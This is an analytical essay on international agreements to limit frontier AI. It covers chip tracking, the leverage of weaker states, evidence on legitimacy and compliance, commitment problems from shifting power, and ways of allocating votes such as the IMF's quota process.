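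Chips that already exist have no guarantee processors. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight proposed AI agreements. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that states could track new chips and control those in monitored facilities, at least for now. Finding hidden chips is harder, and gets harder as developers need less compute to build a dangerous system. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI had traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

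These exits are much more useful to some states than to others. A government with chip factories, large stocks of older chips and skilled engineers could recover some freedom of action within a few years, but a country that imports all its chips could not. The same ruleset would therefore bind that country more tightly than it would bind states that make chips.

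## Weaker states' consent and later shifts in power

Realists judge a seating rule by whether the agreement holds. Allocating votes by compute could fail that test in two ways. States with few chips might withhold something needed for enforcement, and a state that had grown stronger might stop accepting terms set when it was weak.

### What states with little compute can withhold

Shared rules for AI chips would need many governments' help. Aarne and Petrie envisage inspectors at the factories that make the chips' guarantee processors, and a register of chip plants, AI chips and data centres. Testers would also examine a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in 1,000 and someone had slipped in 1,000 altered devices, they would have a 63% chance of testing at least one altered device. If the country hosting the factory let them test only one in 10,000, the chance would fall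 below 10%.

What a state can gain by refusing such help depends on how easily the strong states could do without it:

| Form of help | Who could do damage by refusing alone | What the strong states could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying chip-making equipment and materials | The Netherlands, Japan | Develop their own suppliers over many years |
| Admitting inspectors to chip factories | Taiwan, South Korea | Test chips after export |
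| Turning evaders away | Any country that can obtain enough chips | Pay, impose sanctions or use sabotage |
| Enforcing export controls | A few trading hubs | Sell the hubs fewer chips |
| Providing data-centre sites and energy | Almost nobody | Build elsewhere |

A realist must count the leverage of the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, because each could do serious harm alone. ASML's monopoly is the clearest case, and Japanese companies make most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that factories use to print circuits. But ASML's most advanced machines contain a light source made in California, so the United States could retaliate, and machines already in use would keep running for a while. Even so, a rule that matched votes to leverage would give these four countries more weight than a rule that matched votes to compute.

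Sites and energy give a single country very little leverage. Suppose the leading state wants to build a data centre that is worth 5 units to it, and ten countries could host it. If one refuses, the state builds in another and loses almost nothing. It would lose the 5 units only if all ten refused.

Weaker states could also pool their resources. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose that mid-sized economies build frontier models together. They estimate that the leading computing cluster will cost about $21 billion in 2028, which is hard for one such country to afford but easier for ten. In their figures, the G7 countries other than the United States had only about 7% as much compute as the United States in October 2025. But 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States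 and China.

In the 100-unit example, a joint project that raised the coalition's disagreement payoff from 10 to 18 would raise its share from 35 to 39. If four countries split the extra 4 units equally, each would gain 1. The leading state could offer one of them 2 units to drop out, and if the project could not continue without that country, the leading state would still be 2 units better off than if the project went ahead. The coalition's pooled leverage therefore depends on a contract that stops members from accepting such offers.

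The agreement needs every possible host country to turn evaders away. If 60 countries could each host a hidden data centre, and each independently had a 99% chance of refusing, there would be only a 55% chance that all of them refused. At 99.9% each, the chance would be 94%. One uncooperative country could therefore do a lot of damage, even if it had no chips of its own when the treaty began.

Aarne and Petrie think small amounts of unregistered compute would probably not stop an agreement from controlling the most powerful models. If they are right, a host needs many chips to have much leverage, and the strong states can try to cut off its supply. The host's leverage would grow as developers learned to build dangerous systems with less compute.

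### Fair procedures and compliance

A government might also help because it considers the agreement fair. Egalitarians could argue that equal seats create this belief, and that the belief leads states to cooperate without payments or threats. Survey experiments have tested parts of this argument.

Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Some read a short favourable description of the UN or the IMF, then rated their confidence in it from 0 to 10. A control group gave a rating without reading anything. Every type of description raised average confidence:

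| Quality described | Rise in confidence |
|---|---|
| Good effects on democracy within countries | 0.528 |
| Efficient decision-making | 0.460 |
| Open decision-making | 0.425 |
| Equal distribution of benefits | 0.383 |
| Effective problem-solving | 0.368 |
| Equal say in decisions | 0.256 |

An equal say had the smallest effect, about a quarter of a point. When Dellmuth and colleagues analysed security, economic and climate bodies separately, an equal say had no statistically significant effect in any of them. In security, the field closest to a limit on AI training, only openness and benefits to domestic democracy had a statistically significant effect.

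The experiment may understate how much unequal seats would matter. People usually react more strongly to bad news than to good, so reading that two countries decide everything might lower confidence more than reading about an equal say raises it. Dellmuth and colleagues also cite Tana Johnson's finding that organisations are seen as less legitimate when they give major states a special say.

People's views of fair rules also depend on what their country stands to gain. Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera (2022), in *Public Opinion on Institutional Designs for the United Nations*, found wide support for giving control of UN decisions to bodies that represent citizens more directly. But preferences varied with whether a reform would increase or reduce the home country's influence. The survey covered Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States, according to the campaign group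 Democracy Without Borders. Americans who support fairness in principle might therefore still object to their country having one vote in 193.

Public confidence is very different from state compliance, and citizens rarely decide whether inspectors may enter a data centre. In *How Do International Organizations Elicit Compliance?*, Tokhi, Binder and Ebetürk (2024) came closer to studying state compliance by surveying 978 officials who work for international bodies. The officials read about an imaginary organisation and predicted how far its members would comply, on a scale from −2 (no compliance) to 2 (full compliance), with "don't know" counted as 0.

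Officials predicted compliance 0.145 points higher when every member could take part in decisions than when a few powerful states dominated. Economic sanctions raised predictions by 0.170 points compared with naming and shaming. Inspections had no clear effect compared with members' own reports. All these effects are small, since officials' answers typically differed from the average by about one point. When Tokhi and colleagues left out the "don't know" answers, the evidence for the effect of letting every member take part weakened.

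The fair organisation in this experiment gave every state a chance to participate, which is compatible with weighted votes or even a veto. The result is therefore better evidence for admitting and hearing weaker states than for giving them equal votes. The officials surveyed also reported only what they expected, without judging any real state's behaviour, and just 8.4% of those invited responded.

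Evidence about what governments do is less encouraging for egalitarians. *On Legitimacy Crises and the Resources of Global Governance Institutions* (Bes, Sommerer and Agné 2019) examines the staff and money of 21 international bodies from 1985 to 2015. It finds that legitimacy crises had "surprisingly weak" effects overall, although criticism from elites led to deep cuts in the short and medium term. Street protests took longer to have an effect, so an AI inspectorate should worry more about losing the support of finance ministers. The study measured resources and did not test whether members of an unpopular body break more of its rules.

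### Buying compliance

A realist can accept all these findings and reply that strong states can pay weaker ones to comply, or punish them if they don't, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would.

Suppose a country could earn 6 units by secretly hosting an evader's data centre, but would lose AI services worth 8 if inspectors caught it. With a 60% chance of detection, the expected loss is only 4.8, so the country would gain by hosting the evader. The agreement's leaders could deter it by raising the value of the services above 10 or the chance of detection above 75%. But if the government placed a value of 1.5 on keeping rules it considered fair, the expected loss from cheating would rise to 6.3, and it would refuse without being offered more.

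In this example, fairness saves the strong states some money or some inspections. The saving could be large if they cannot tell which governments are tempted, because without fairness they might have to offer better services to all 60 possible hosts. But AI services may be cheap to supply once a system exists, and no study has measured what a government would give up to keep a fair rule. The realist reply is therefore strong for countries that want the services and weak for those that can do without them or hide well.

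Sanctions also depend on other countries, because they may be too small to deter a violator if a third of its trading partners ignore them. Weaker states' opinions can matter even to the strongest powers. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) expects great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations if no chips can enforce the rules. Finke adds that a good reputation is most valuable when states with advanced AI still gain from trade with states without it, and those gains may not last.

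### Fearon's commitment problem

Terms that suit all states today may not suit them later. In 1995 Fearon explained how an expected shift in power can make states fight a war that leaves both worse off. A rising state cannot credibly promise not to demand better terms once it is strong. A declining state that foresees this may prefer to fight while it still has the advantage.

Suppose a leading state and its rival divide 100 units in each of two periods. In the first, failure to agree would give the leader 40 and the rival 10, so Nash's solution gives the leader 65 and the rival 35. By the second, the rival has overtaken the leader, and failure to agree would give the leader 5 and the rival 65. Nash's solution now gives the leader only 20, for a total of 85 over both periods. If racing at the start would bring the leader a total of 90, it should race, even if the rival would then get only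 20 and the race would waste the remaining 90 of the 200 units.

Both would do better if the rival accepted 65 instead of 80 in the second period, which would bring the leader's total to 100. The rival would promise this at the start, but the leader has little reason to believe it, because by the second period the chance to race has gone and the rival can insist on 80.

A treaty could try to solve the problem by setting in advance a rule for later terms. The next table gives the leader's total under four rules. If the two states fail to agree in the second period, the leader gets 10 and the rival 40 after a small shift in power, and, as before, 5 and 65 after a large one. The leader joins only if it expects a total of at least 90.

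| Terms in the two periods | Small shift | Large shift |
|---|---|---|
| 65 for the leader in both | 75 (rival leaves) | 70 (rival leaves) |
| 50 for each side in both | 100 (holds) | 55 (rival leaves) |
| Nash's solution, recalculated for the second | 100 (holds) | 85 (leader races) |
| 65 for the leader, then just enough to keep the rival in | 125 (holds) | 100 (holds) |

Terms fixed at today's balance of power fail whether the shift is small or large. The rival would leave in the second period, and the leader, foreseeing this, would race at the start. Equal terms hold after a small shift, because 50 is always more than either side could get alone, but fail after a large one, because the rival could get 65 by leaving.

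Giving the rival just enough to stay works in both cases, but the treaty's drafters must forecast what the rival could get years later. It also works only if the rival must either keep the treaty or leave it. If the rival could stop complying during new talks and collect its 65 while the talks continued, it could hold out for 80 again.

Votes only partly control these payoffs, as earlier examples showed. But the payoffs in the table still pose a problem for the realist, because a rising state may leave if votes don't follow power, while a declining state may refuse to join if they follow it closely.

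### How slowly the IMF adjusts its votes

The Security Council has added no permanent members since 1945. The IMF's founding treaty requires it to review members' quotas at least every five years, but its record shows that adjusting them can be slow even when everyone accepts the principle.

The most recent shift in IMF quota shares dates from a review completed in 2010, which was meant to move 6% of shares to underrepresented members, according to T20 Brasil's *Reimagining the IMF*. Members could pay for their new quotas only after 26 January 2016, as the IMF explains. The next review closed in 2020 without changing any quotas. In 2023 the IMF raised quotas by 50%, as Caixin Global's *China Renews Calls for IMF Quota Reform* (2025) reports, but it raised them all by the same proportion, so relative shares stayed the same. The current review is due to end in 2028, so the next agreed shift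 will probably come at least 18 years after the last.

Boston University's *The IMF’s 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula* puts emerging and developing economies at 60% of world output but 40% of IMF votes. The 60% figure adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, and at market exchange rates their share of output is closer to 40%. Forethought notes that the IMF's formula blends the two methods, with a 60% weight on market rates. China is underrepresented on either measure, with about 6% of the votes and roughly 17% of world output at market rates.

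IMF members have not agreed on a better quota formula. The IMF's *Diriyah Guiding Principles on IMF Quota and Governance Reforms* (2026) record that views differ on whether the current formula, from 2008, still meets its own standards. They also call for gradual change that avoids large gains or losses for any member in a single review. Gradual change reassures declining states, but it makes rising states wait longer for larger quotas.

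The United States can also veto any shift in IMF quotas. In October 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the IMF had sufficient resources (*Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions*, 2026). The countries that would gain are also divided. Reza Baqir, a former governor of Pakistan's central bank, told GlobalCapital that other emerging economies have less incentive to unite behind reform because China would gain more than they would (*West keeping grip on IMF risks global ‘fragmentation’*).

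No rising power has left the IMF over this delay, which counts against the simplest version of the realist prediction. China has instead built alternatives, including a development bank that began work in 2016 without the United States as a member. Another lender does the IMF little harm, but a second group of AI developers outside a treaty could defeat the treaty's purpose.

### A seven-month lead

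Negotiators have much less time with AI. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of the next closest, China's. The IMF's last shift in votes took more than five years to take effect, over eight times as long as that lead.

The lead in models also looks much smaller than the lead in hardware. The United States has about seven times as much compute as China, but by Finke's figure China could match today's American models within a year. If a treaty stopped the best American models from improving, and Chinese developers continued at their usual pace until they caught up, the lead in models would vanish in about seven months. The United States would still have more chips, but it would have given up an advantage that it could not quickly recover. Signing could therefore make it the declining party in Fearon's problem.

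The limit on compute that Finke considers would stop progress less completely, since better methods and data would continue to improve models. Finke recommends an agreement that ends after five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit safely. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A party could also leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

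The notice period is based on how long it takes to build a data centre. If a state outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtained enough chips for a training run at the limit and started building a data centre, members would have time to respond, because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. Four months is short for a treaty notice period, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements. It might still be too long for a leader that believed a rival was secretly preparing to race.

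Exit clauses of this kind have a mixed record. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, thirty years after signing it, because it wanted defences that the treaty banned. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still do not recognise the withdrawal. Finke would leave out the clause if no outside state could realistically catch up, partly because the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was relatively successful.

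That treaty slowed the building of warships for more than a decade, but it allowed Japan only three tons of large warships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. Japan later demanded equality, gave notice in 1934 that it would leave when it could not get it, and was free of the limits two years later. An AI treaty that preserved the American lead by giving China a lower training limit would invite the same demand.

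### Expiry dates and compute formulas

An expiry date lets a rising state wait for better terms instead of leaving the agreement, and it limits how long a declining state is bound. But developers who expect the limits to end can prepare for a sprint, as Finke points out. They could stockpile chips and plan training runs for the day after expiry. Renewal can also fail. The United States and Russia extended the New START treaty once, for five years, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the treaty has since expired without a replacement.

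Automatic reweighting would avoid the IMF's delays, because no member would have to vote to reduce its own share. The obvious formula is to allocate votes by share of world compute. Suppose the United States has 72% of the votes, China 10% and everyone else 18%. If China doubled its compute while the others' stayed the same, its share of the votes would rise to 18% and the American share would fall to 65%. To get back to 72%, the United States would need 36% more compute. The formula would therefore reward both countries for building faster, even though the treaty is meant to slow the race.

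Counting only chips registered with inspectors would improve the formula, since it would give states a reason to declare their chips. The treaty could also cap each state's votes or average its chip count over several years. Averaging would reduce the reward for a sudden build-up but bring back some of the delay the formula was meant to remove.

Giving the United States and China equal votes would require no formula for allocating votes and no forecast of future power. Neither country could gain votes by buying chips, and a moderate change in their relative power would not make the terms obsolete. Giving every state one vote has the same advantages, but it would not reassure a declining leader, which could be outvoted on every decision from the first day.

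### Uncertainty about who will lead

Equality might also appeal to states that don't know how strong they will be. A government that leads now but expects to fall behind has a selfish reason to want rules that treat weaker states well. This resembles Rawls's veil of ignorance, except that the uncertainty is real and governments can make forecasts.

Suppose votes will follow leverage, so that whichever of two states leads in ten years gets 65 units and the other gets 35. Under equal terms each gets 50. A state with probability q of leading expects

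65q + 35(1 − q) = 35 + 30q

from votes that follow leverage. This is less than 50 only if q is below one half. A state that thinks it will probably still be ahead should therefore reject equality, even if it is far from certain.

Fear of falling behind can change this. If the government thought being the weaker party to a much stronger AI power would be worth nothing, votes that followed leverage would be worth only 65q to it. It would then prefer equality unless q, its chance of leading, was above 77%.

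The United States may well think its chance is higher than that, given its large and growing share of the world's compute. If it puts its chance of leading at 85%, votes allocated by leverage are worth 60.5 to it in the ordinary case, and about 55 even if coming second is worth nothing. Both figures are above 50, so it has no self-interested reason to accept equality.

A leader that worries about its future can instead demand a permanent privilege. In 1945, the five founding members of the United Nations that held vetoes made sure that they could not lose their seats without their consent, even if their power later declined. Uncertainty can therefore count against equality as well as for it, because it makes such a guarantee more attractive to the leader. The rival's best answer is that it would leave a treaty with fixed terms once it was strong enough, which would make the guarantee worthless.

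The argument also does little to support equality for the smallest states. Tuvalu knows that it will not lead in AI, so it can favour one vote per state without being uncertain about its future rank. Only a few countries near the top have reason to doubt theirs, and out of self-interest they might accept equality only among themselves.

However, a government that is confident about who will lead for the next five years may have little idea who will lead in thirty. This uncertainty gives it a selfish reason to accept a treaty with vetoes now and equal votes later. The bargain would be hardest to reach with a leading state that expects advanced AI to make its lead permanent, because that state would be as sure of its position in thirty years as in five.
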